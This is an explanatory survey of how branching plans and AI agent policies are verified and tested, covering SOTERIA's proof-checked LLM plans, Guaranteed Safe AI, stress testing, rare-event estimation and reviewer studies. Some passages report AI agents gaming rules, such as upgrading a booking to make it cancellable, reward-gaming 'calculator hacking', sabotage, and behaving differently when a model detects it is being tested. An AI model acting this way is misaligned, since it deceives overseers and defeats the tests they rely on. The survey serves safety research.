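*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies machine proof to plans written by language models. The agents handle customer requests by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, look up or cancel an airline reservation. Before the agent calls any tool, the language model writes a plan in a small programming language. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that the plan follows the airline's rules. If the proof fails, the model receives an explanation of the error and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

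The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each link between nodes carries at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take the link. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent looks up the reservation and works out how many hours ago the customer made it. If the customer made it 24 hours ago or less, the agent cancels it. Otherwise, the agent declines.

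SOTERIA gives every node a formula, called a symbolic state, that describes all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. Dafny therefore does not have to try this plan with a one-hour-old reservation, then a two-hour-old one and so on. Just before the branch, the age of the reservation could be any number that the time calculation can return. The formula gains "24 or less" on one branch and "more than 24" on the other. Where branches rejoin, the new formula requires only that one of the incoming formulas be true. Each formula holds at its node whichever path led there, so the formulas serve the same purpose as the separate conditions for odd- and even-numbered stops.

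SOTERIA uses these formulas to make three checks. One concerns each tool's contract, which sets a requirement on the tool's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The formula at a node, together with the guard, must imply that the inputs of the next tool call are valid. Another check, for progress, requires that every node be reachable and that the guards leaving it cover every case. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case, but a plan with "less than 24" and "more than 24" would get stuck on a reservation exactly 24 hours old.

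The remaining check is whether every path obeys the airline's policy. Many of the policy's rules concern the order of events, so SOTERIA adds an imaginary log to the proof. The log records each relevant tool call with its inputs and result, and which earlier results were used to produce each value. At every point where the plan can end, the log must satisfy every rule.

The cancellation plan fails this check. Under the airline's policy, before cancelling a trip, an agent must confirm that the customer has not flown any part of it. The formula for this rule requires every cancellation in the log to come after a flown-status check on the same reservation that shows no part has been flown. On the branch for recent reservations, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status checks, so Dafny reports an error and SOTERIA rejects the plan. Without verification, the mistake could easily have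 gone through, because the airline's cancellation tool does not enforce the rule.

SOTERIA also rejects any plan that contains a loop, which rules out strong cyclic plans, such as knocking on a door until somebody answers. A plan that passes the progress check must therefore end, but it may end at a node where the agent declines the request.

Long plans are easier to prove if they reuse parts that are already proved. SOTERIA keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as a single tool, and the proof relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of rechecking its details. He and colleagues tested the library on airline tasks with the model GPT-5.4-mini. Dafny verified the plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. Plans that failed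 without the library usually broke a rule and needed a new design, whereas most of the remaining failures with it were syntax errors, which are easier to fix by retrying.

### What the proofs added to a runtime monitor

The full evaluation used 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files, documents and computer terminals. He and colleagues ran them with four language models and compared SOTERIA with agents that had no safeguards and with three systems that check each action as the agent proposes it. Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, was 100% for SOTERIA with every model on every set of tasks, and at most 93% for the alternatives.

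The proofs were responsible for only a small part of this. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues started with unverified plans and added the parts of SOTERIA one after another:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 13 | 54% | 27 |
| With verification | 80% | 10 | 56% | 24 |
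| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 12 | 58% | 22 |
| With a runtime monitor as well | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The runtime monitor adds each proposed tool call to the log of what the agent has actually done and blocks the call if it would break a rule. He and colleagues say the monitor is needed because Dafny may not have verified the whole plan and because the agent may not follow it. The second reason probably mattered more for GPT-5.4-mini, since Dafny verified nearly all of that model's plans when the library was available. In these tests the agent could use the plan as guidance but choose its own actions. SOTERIA's strict mode allows only the actions in the plan, but this also blocks harmless ones, such as looking up another reservation when the customer asks about it.

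A monitor can't fully replace the proofs. One rule in the file tasks requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. A monitor can't determine at the time of writing whether the agent will read the file later, but a proof can establish that every successful branch of the plan includes that step. The plan also gives a blocked agent something else to try. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. But the advantage in completed tasks is less certain than the advantage in conformance. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit on retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48%, with overlapping margins of error.

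The 100% figure also needs careful reading, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. A language model drafted the formulas from the written policies, and the researchers reviewed them by hand and added what was missing, which brought the total to 98. While auditing the results, they still found and corrected policy rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out. Proofs could not have revealed these mistakes, because a plan can satisfy a formula that misstates the policy.

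For example, in one of the airline tasks, an agent without safeguards upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets customers cancel business-class reservations. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround. Their formula for eligibility requires an earlier lookup that shows business class or another valid reason for cancelling. An agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and then cancelling. Unless another rule forbids this, somebody has to find the loophole by reading the formula and working out what it permits.

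The proofs also assume that the tools behave as their contracts specify. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, SOTERIA stops the task, which is a sensible fallback for an unmodelled outcome. This catches only faults that show up in the result. A faulty tool could cancel a second reservation along with the right one and still return a result that satisfies its contract.

### When the policy is a neural network

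A neural network takes the numbers that describe a state, passes them through layers of simple calculating units called neurons, and scores each action. The policy is to take the action with the highest score. Unlike a SOTERIA plan with its guards, the network has no list of rules that people and programs can read.

Suppose a network replaces the workers' rule for refilling the medicine box. Line 2 of the proof relied on the workers refilling every box that had 2 to 11 hours left at an even-numbered checkpoint. The reviewer now has to check whether the network gives "send on" the higher score for any reading from 2 to 11. If it never does, the rest of the line still holds. Ten readings are easy to try one by one, but a network with 20 inputs that can each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to try.

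*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) describes a way to check states in groups. The user supplies a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stop is even-numbered" and "at least 7 hours are left", and the program groups states that have the same answers. It then draws a link from group A to group B if, in at least one state in A, the network chooses an action that can lead to B. If no chain of links connects the starting groups to a group containing a failure, the policy is safe. The groups reachable from the start together form an invariant.

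This method can raise false alarms. A link into group B may arrive at one state while the link out of B starts from another, so a chain of links may not match any real path. Finer conditions can remove the false alarm, but they create more groups. The program in the paper did not automate the choice of conditions, so the user has to find ones that are detailed enough for the proof and few enough for the program to finish.

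Testing for links takes most of the computing time. The networks in the paper use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and a network with 100 of them can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Vinzent and colleagues found that testing every possible link exactly was too slow to be practical, so their program runs easier tests first. For example, it may check whether the network ever selects a particular action anywhere in the group. If it doesn't, the program can skip every link that depends on that action.

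Another shortcut allows fractions where the model has only whole numbers, so the program can use a faster solver made for neural networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, the link does not exist. If the solver finds one with 4.5 hours on the gauge, the program can try again, once with 4 or less and once with 5 or more. With these shortcuts, the method could outperform both a program that listed every reachable state and one that checked only paths of limited length. The benchmarks were small planning problems, such as moving blocks or sliding tiles.

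The paper's definition of safety does not require a policy to make progress. If the network chooses an action that is impossible in the current state, execution stops, so a policy that got stuck at the first step would still count as safe.

Researchers had much more success verifying a network's single decisions than long sequences of them. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft approaches. Researchers proposed compressing its very large table of advice into neural networks, and others proved properties of individual pieces of advice, such as that the network recommends a turn in a certain kind of encounter. But each turn changes the positions of the aircraft and so affects the next piece of advice, which means that proofs about single pieces of advice don't rule out a collision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung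 Tran analysed this whole loop for an early prototype. Even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flew in a straight line, they found encounters that ended in collisions.

Kolly and Segerie wrote in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that the best methods for verifying a neural network's single decisions could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. For agents that act repeatedly, they said, verification still worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. Ammann is also cautious about such agents in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writing that it may not be feasible to find an explicit proof that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable.

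Ammann suggests training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes the desired property if it passes a check. The number of legs remaining is a simple certificate for the medicine plan, because it falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For a power grid, a trained network might assign every state a number that falls as the grid returns to normal. Finding this function may take a great deal of computation, but she expects checking it to take far less. The check still has to cover every relevant state, so testing the function on a large sample is not enough.

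### A plan that comes with its own proof

If checking a proof is easier than finding one, a reviewer could ask the planner to supply the proof. David Dalrymple ("davidad") proposed this for very capable AI in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that he now considers largely outdated. He suggests letting powerful AI systems guide the search for a proof, provided that they can affect only how long the checking takes, not whether the answer is correct. A wrong proof would fail the check, so the planner would gain nothing by supplying one.

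*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a general framework with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. In the medicine example, it includes the length of the legs and the location of the ice. The safety specification defines what is acceptable, for example that no box arrives without cooling. The verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof covering every path or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The framework also allows weaker estimates that become more reliable with more computation.

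Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Testing also relies on the conditions of use being similar enough to the test conditions, and a powerful AI system may change the conditions of use by acting. Their own framework is demanding too, because the world model should include every future effect relevant to the safety specification.

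In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that machine proofs will apply only to heavily simplified descriptions of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars. Its engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not disable the computer.

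*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, argues that a model can leave out details and still support a sound proof, as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. It may also allow for more. The medicine model, for instance, does not predict how long any leg will take or give probabilities. The proof holds for every combination of legs between three and five hours, so nobody needs to model the traffic. However, this approach can reject good plans. The essay describes a test that would declare a virus harmless only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and concedes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

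A medicine model that allowed for delays like the two-day leg in Nepal would be more accurate, but no plan to send the medicine could pass, because the box holds only 24 hours of ice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this objection more generally, calling it "risible" to claim that models can be both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. Another, on the Alignment Forum copy, wonders how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, given that the framework is supposed to cover AI systems capable of exploiting that psychology.

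The co-author accepts part of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. For AI systems that might manipulate people, it proposes preventing direct contact with people and releasing only answers that have passed the verifier.

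The essay also recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy when they disagree. One version approves a step only if a simple backup system could still recover afterwards, so the proof has to look only a short way ahead. Monitoring is useful even if the guarantee is real, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and a monitor can sometimes detect that the condition has failed. For example, a driver who has been on the road for six hours knows that the three-to-five-hour model is wrong and can look for a refrigerator. The commenter who called the claims risible thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but overlooks this condition in arguing that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

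But the monitor works only if it measures the right thing and the backup can still help. A gauge that shows how much ice is left would not show that the vaccine next to the ice had frozen. A driver halfway through a two-day delay may have no refrigerator within reach. Kolly and Segerie similarly note that the mathematics in Dalrymple's earlier plan can handle possibilities that people know about but cannot assign a probability to, though it does not solve the problem of possibilities that nobody has thought of.

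### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its first director and has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

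In November 2025 he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. AI companies were improving their models faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without ARIA's help. The programme put the money into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page later announced that the agency had also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity.

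Ammann, who has taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. She still lists power grids, supply chains and medical devices as later applications, but the work is starting with software, where proofs have the best record. In an earlier US military research programme, a formally verified microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Software also suits this kind of proof because, unlike with a mountain road, engineers can write down exactly what a program's instructions do.

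The newest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The call opened on 4 September 2026. Each team must state its assumptions and the kinds of attack it has considered, and a separate team of testers will try to break the finished software. The testers can attack the assumptions, which the proof checker takes as given.

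## Tests that sample branches or search for bad ones

Testers carry out a plan or simulate it to see whether it fails. They don't need an invariant or even a readable policy, so they can test neural networks that are too large for the available proof methods. But each run follows only one path, so testers have to decide which paths to try and what the results imply about the rest.

### Random runs

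The simplest method is to sample outcomes at random, with the same probabilities as in real use. If a plan fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, 3/*n* is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

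The bound is the same for a plan with a thousand paths as for one with a billion, because the calculation does not use the number of branches. But it gives little information about any particular path. If the medicine passes 20 checkpoints and each reading is equally likely to be cold or warm, there are 1,048,576 possible paths, and 10,000 random runs have only about a 1% chance of including a given one.

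States are much easier to cover than paths. Each run passes through half of the 40 combinations of checkpoint and reading, so a mistake that appears whenever the box is warm at checkpoint 4 will probably show up within the first few runs, but one that needs an exact sequence of 20 readings will probably be missed. A missed mistake matters more if people use the plan often or the failure is serious. Even 10,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 spoiled boxes in a million journeys.

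Self-driving cars show how large the required number of runs can get. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that people drove in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. The 3/*n* bound for that distance is about 210 times the human rate.

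Measuring the death rate of a fleet that does have fatal crashes takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Safer cars would need even more miles for the same precision, because deaths would be rarer.

The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If 10,000 test journeys use only 20 trucks, and a truck's cooling unit either works on every journey or fails on every journey, the testers have effectively carried out 20 trials. The upper bound on the share of bad trucks is then about 14%, not 0.03%. If all the journeys take place in summer, the testers learn very little about freezing in winter.

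### Searching for the likeliest failure

When failures are rare, testers can search for them deliberately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. (The ACAS Xu networks belong to the same family; researchers proved properties of their single decisions.) They counted a simulated encounter as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

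Their search program controls the chance events in the simulator, in this case how the pilots fly when they aren't following the system's advice. It scores each simulated encounter by adding up the log probabilities of these events. Maximising this sum also maximises the probability of the whole sequence, so the search favours plausible flying over bizarre flying. It then adds a reward if the encounter ends in a failure, or subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't. Subtracting the distance gives near misses a better score than wide ones, which guides the search towards failures.

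The search runs thousands of simulations from the same starting positions and spends more of them on choices that have scored well, while still trying others. It doesn't need access to the internal workings of ACAS X or the simulator. It picks only the seeds, which are numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator. Reusing the same seeds replays the same encounter.

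The search found 18 failures in 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 in 100 encounters between three. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time. The starting positions were already likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then selected unfavourable flying, so these rates are not estimates of how often ACAS X fails. In a separate set of almost six million randomly generated encounters, the failure rate was about 1.7 in 10,000.

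Some of the failures involved manoeuvres that pilots hardly ever make. Others exposed a weakness in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In certain three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The system's developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

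Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. So although ACAS X was safer overall, replacing TCAS with it would introduce some failures that TCAS avoided. For example, ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

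A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The search is also limited to events in the simulator, where sensors had no noise and pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. Developers therefore also test such systems in flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes scripted encounters in controlled airspace, which also help to check the simulation tools. It also describes a nine-month evaluation in which ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS directly, flew across the United States.

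Guided search doesn't always beat random testing. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), two fuzzers (programs that generate test cases automatically) found more failures than random testing on every problem except a simulated moon landing, where all the methods did equally well. The choice of search method can also matter a great deal. On ACAS Xu, one fuzzer improved on the other's results by an average of 175%.

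*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) steered random walks towards states from which a policy seemed to take unnecessary detours. In a problem about unloading aircraft parts, this raised the share of test states with a confirmed mistake from 35.9% to 51.8%. In Floortile, another planning problem, it lowered the share from 11.3% to 5.2%. Testers who don't know what the mistakes look like would therefore benefit from leaving some runs unguided.

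### Telling a bug from bad luck

In one of the three-aircraft encounters, an aircraft had another below it and a third closing in from above. Lee and colleagues were not sure that any advice could have kept all three apart. If a failure is unavoidable, the policy is not at fault and retraining it would not help. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a situation as a bug only if some other policy would do better in it.

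Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply this idea to safety. They compare a crash where an object hits the car, which no choice by the driver could have ruled out, with one where the policy accelerates towards a wall. The second crash is a bug because the policy could have avoided it. But if the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier, the state at that corner is also a bug, because the policy crashed from there and another policy would not have. A tester who knows that a state is a bug therefore still doesn't know which decision to change.

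They therefore look for the fault, the decision after which failure can no longer be avoided with certainty. In one of their test problems, a truck on a straight road must not drive past either end, and it can change its speed by one unit per step. Suppose the brakes always work and the truck is moving at speed 3, three units from the end. If it brakes now, it moves two units, then one, and stops just in time. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the end still moving at 3, and braking then carries it three units too far. The fault is the decision not to brake, even though the truck is still on the road immediately afterwards.

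Jain and colleagues' method begins by looking for runs that end in failure. A program follows the policy from a random starting state, and whenever an action has several possible outcomes, it favours the one that seems closest to failure. For the truck, the distance to the end of the road can serve as a rough measure. If several outcomes seem equally close, the program can look further ahead. They ran each of five versions 1,000 times on every test problem. The biased versions generally found many more failures than uniform random sampling, and those with unlimited look-ahead did best but took much longer. In a problem about stacking blocks, none of the versions found a failure.

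For each state on a failed run, another program then checks whether any policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from there. TarjanSafe usually did this within a fraction of a second, although it can waste time exploring the same states repeatedly. (The later iPI algorithm of Schmalz and Jain handles those cases.) To find the fault, the program works backwards along the run and looks for a decision that leads from a safe state to one that may be unsafe. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. A failed run has no fault if its starting state was already unsafe, so some of the remaining 14% may have had no fault to find.

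Jain and colleagues expected the search to be easier if it looked only for alternatives that change one or two of the policy's decisions on any run. If changing one decision is enough, a developer may be able to repair the policy without retraining it from scratch. But these limited searches found far fewer bugs and were no faster at confirming them. A safe alternative often loops forever, and a policy that doesn't already do so may need a decision changed each time around the loop.

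Like an invariant, this method doesn't show whether the policy reaches its goal, so endless loops and parked trucks count as safe. A decision that most people would consider sensible can therefore count as a fault. In some versions of the truck problem, braking can fail. If it can fail any number of times in a row, no moving truck is certain to stop, so the decision to set off is a fault, however unlikely those repeated failures are. A tester who finds a fault still has to ask how probable the resulting failure was and what the policy would have had to give up to avoid it.

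Developers can also use bugs to improve a policy. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of situations in which one is an easier version of the other. A policy that consistently does worse in the easier situation must have a bug there, so the tester can find bugs without knowing the best possible result. They then started some training runs from the situations where they had found bugs. Across six games and simplified driving tasks, the number of bugs fell clearly in two and slightly in two, with mixed results in the others.

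After retraining, success on the same test cases is weak evidence of safety, because the developers have trained the policy to pass them. The 3/*n* bound applies only to randomly chosen runs, not to ones found by a search, so testers need new random runs to use it for the retrained policy.

### Learning from logged decisions

Sometimes testers have no good simulator and can't experiment safely, but have records of other people's decisions and what happened next. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of records that it could use to judge a new treatment policy. But the doctors weren't following that policy, so few of the records show what would happen if someone did.

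Suppose the doctors had an 80% chance of choosing what the new policy would choose at each decision. Of 10,000 records, about 1,074 would match the policy throughout ten decisions, 115 throughout 20 and only 12 throughout 30. If all 115 patients who matched for 20 decisions survived, the 3/*n* bound on the death rate would be 2.6%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 matching patients. One death among the 115 would raise the estimated death rate by almost a percentage point.

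Testers can learn more from the records by analysing individual states instead of whole histories. With 20 checkpoints, two readings and two possible actions, the medicine plan has 80 combinations, and 10,000 recorded journeys contain 200,000 decisions, an average of 2,500 for each combination. The tester can estimate what usually follows each combination and then calculate how well the new policy would do. But this works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as how long the box has been warm. The tester also can't calculate the result of an action that nobody has taken in a given state.

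Omer Gottesman and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that judgements about treatment policies can be misleading because of how researchers summarise a patient's history and how much their estimates vary. Confounding can also mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look sicker than their charts suggest, the drug will appear harmful in the records, and a policy that avoids it will appear better than it is.

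Developers can reduce the mismatch between a chatbot's logged conversations and a new model by using each log only up to the decision they want to test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The old and new models don't have to agree at every turn, because the test covers only the new model's next reply.

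Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with what happened after release. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. For prohibited content, in the cases where the method could be compared with an older test based on prompts that had caused trouble before, it was right 92% of the time and the older test was right 54% of the time. Overall, however, the method was only as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, since many of the rates had hardly changed.

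The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in users' conversations between models mattered less. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

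The test stops after one reply, so it doesn't follow the new model along the branches that its own replies create. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early multi-turn experiments, but they were mostly studying chats. An agent that edits files or sends messages changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, so testing it requires simulating those files and the people who answer its messages.

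### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

If 100,000 sampled replies contain no case of a dangerous behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 3 in 100,000. A model that writes a billion replies could still produce 30,000 cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that replaying conversations loses precision for the same reason when the behaviour is rare enough.

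Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out the problem of estimating rare events in language models in 2024. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), they introduced methods that search for the inputs responsible for a rare output, and another that uses the model's internal activations. The search methods use importance sampling, which changes how inputs are sampled so that the rare event becomes common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

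*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies to a single prompt. It samples from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model produces a certain harmful reply once in 10 million attempts and the altered model produces it once in ten, each appearance counts as a millionth of a failure.

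The estimate goes wrong if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's failures. Suppose the original also produces a second harmful reply nine times in 10 million, for a total failure rate of one in a million, but the altered model produces this reply only once in 10 million. A test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure and give an estimate of one in 10 million, ten times too low. If the second kind turns up once, it has a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to almost 1%, about 9,000 times too high. The altered model may fail often in both tests, so many failures don't show that the estimate is reliable.

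Another approach is to break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A tester needs about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. If the event lies at the end of six stages, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the tester can start 1,000 runs at each stage, continue from the successful ones, and multiply the six success rates to estimate the event's probability. This takes 6,000 runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a method of this kind to a model's activations. The method depends on a score that rises as the model approaches the failure, so it will miss a failure that occurs without such a rise.

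*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. The researchers estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each prompt and measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add more prompts. By extending the trend, they could forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts assume that the trend continues and that later users write prompts similar to the test prompts. A new way around a model's safeguards could break both assumptions as soon as it became public.

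The choice of prompts matters just as much for newer methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents RARETRAP, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It triggered severe overuse of computing resources in ten open-weight models and two frontier models, and estimated how often this would happen with prompts drawn from a reference distribution that the researchers defined. If real users write different prompts, the actual rate may be much higher or lower.

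A developer who wants to fix a rare behaviour also needs to see typical examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour but are otherwise as likely as possible under the original model. Adaptive stress testing similarly looks for plausible collisions. The benchmark identifies behaviours such as swearing or switching languages by matching patterns in the text. It is much harder to decide whether an agent has quietly sabotaged a long piece of work, and errors in that judgement limit the accuracy of any estimate of how often sabotage happens.

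### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A collision avoidance system cannot recognise a scripted encounter, but language models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its failure rate in testing is one in 100,000. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 tests will contain no failure. In that case, the testers will calculate an upper bound of one in 10,000, which is a tenth of the true rate in use. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal a failure, but the estimated rate would still be 100 times too low.

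Realistic tests reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less awareness of being tested when they continued real conversations than in traditional evaluations, at a rate similar to that in ordinary use. But testers can replay only situations that have already occurred. To find out what an agent would do with access or abilities that no earlier model had, they must invent a situation, and the agent may notice that it is invented.

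## Experiments on people who review branching plans

Proofs and tests leave some of the checking to people. A program can prove that a plan satisfies a specification, but a person has to decide whether the specification forbids everything it should. SOTERIA's developers, for example, had to correct some of their own formulas. Researchers have studied how well people do parts of this checking, such as judging every path that a set of rules allows, noticing that a branch is missing, or finding a mistake in a language model's plan. Each task is simpler than approving a real branching plan, so the results may not fully apply to that work.

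### Judging every path that the rules allow

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what must be true and when. For example, a rule can require a robot to stay out of an area for the first 30 steps, or to reach the flag at some point during them. The robots could follow any plan that obeyed the rules, and the participants had to decide whether every such plan would win.

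Participants could answer that every permitted plan wins, that some permitted plans lose, or that no plan can obey the rules. For instance, rules that required the robots to reach the flag but not to bring it home would permit some losing plans. Each participant judged 30 combinations of rules and starting positions and got 45% right on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "every permitted plan wins" would have scored about 50%.

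More often than not, participants judged valid rules correctly but also accepted rules that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped searching once they had found one winning plan. In a safety review, accepting bad rules is more dangerous than rejecting good ones.

Thirteen of the participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Scores rose with familiarity, but the correlation was weak (0.28). These thirteen were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An organisation that rechecked only the approvals its experts felt unsure about would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

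Earlier experiments on similar notations involved people with some training and often asked easier questions. Ben Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers a rule and a single sequence of events, and asked whether the sequence obeyed the rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment. The comparison is rough, because Greenman's participants knew the notation and had only two answers to choose from, but the result is consistent with one path being easier to check than all of them. Even these participants had trouble recognising violations. In one round, when the sequence broke the rule, correct answers did not significantly outnumber incorrect ones.

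The capture-the-flag task is close to checking whether every path of a plan is acceptable, but the paths differed because the rules left the robots free to choose, not because the robots observed different outcomes. Most participants were also new to the notation, and they earned only 67 cents for each correct answer, plus a small fee and a possible prize for the best score. Siu and colleagues don't claim that people checking real robots would make mistakes at the same rate.

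### Making reviewers look for a bad path

If people approve bad rules because they stop at the first good path, making them search longer might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up, also called *STL*, with 55 people and a similar game. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent, and participants judged ten sets of rules. This time they had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

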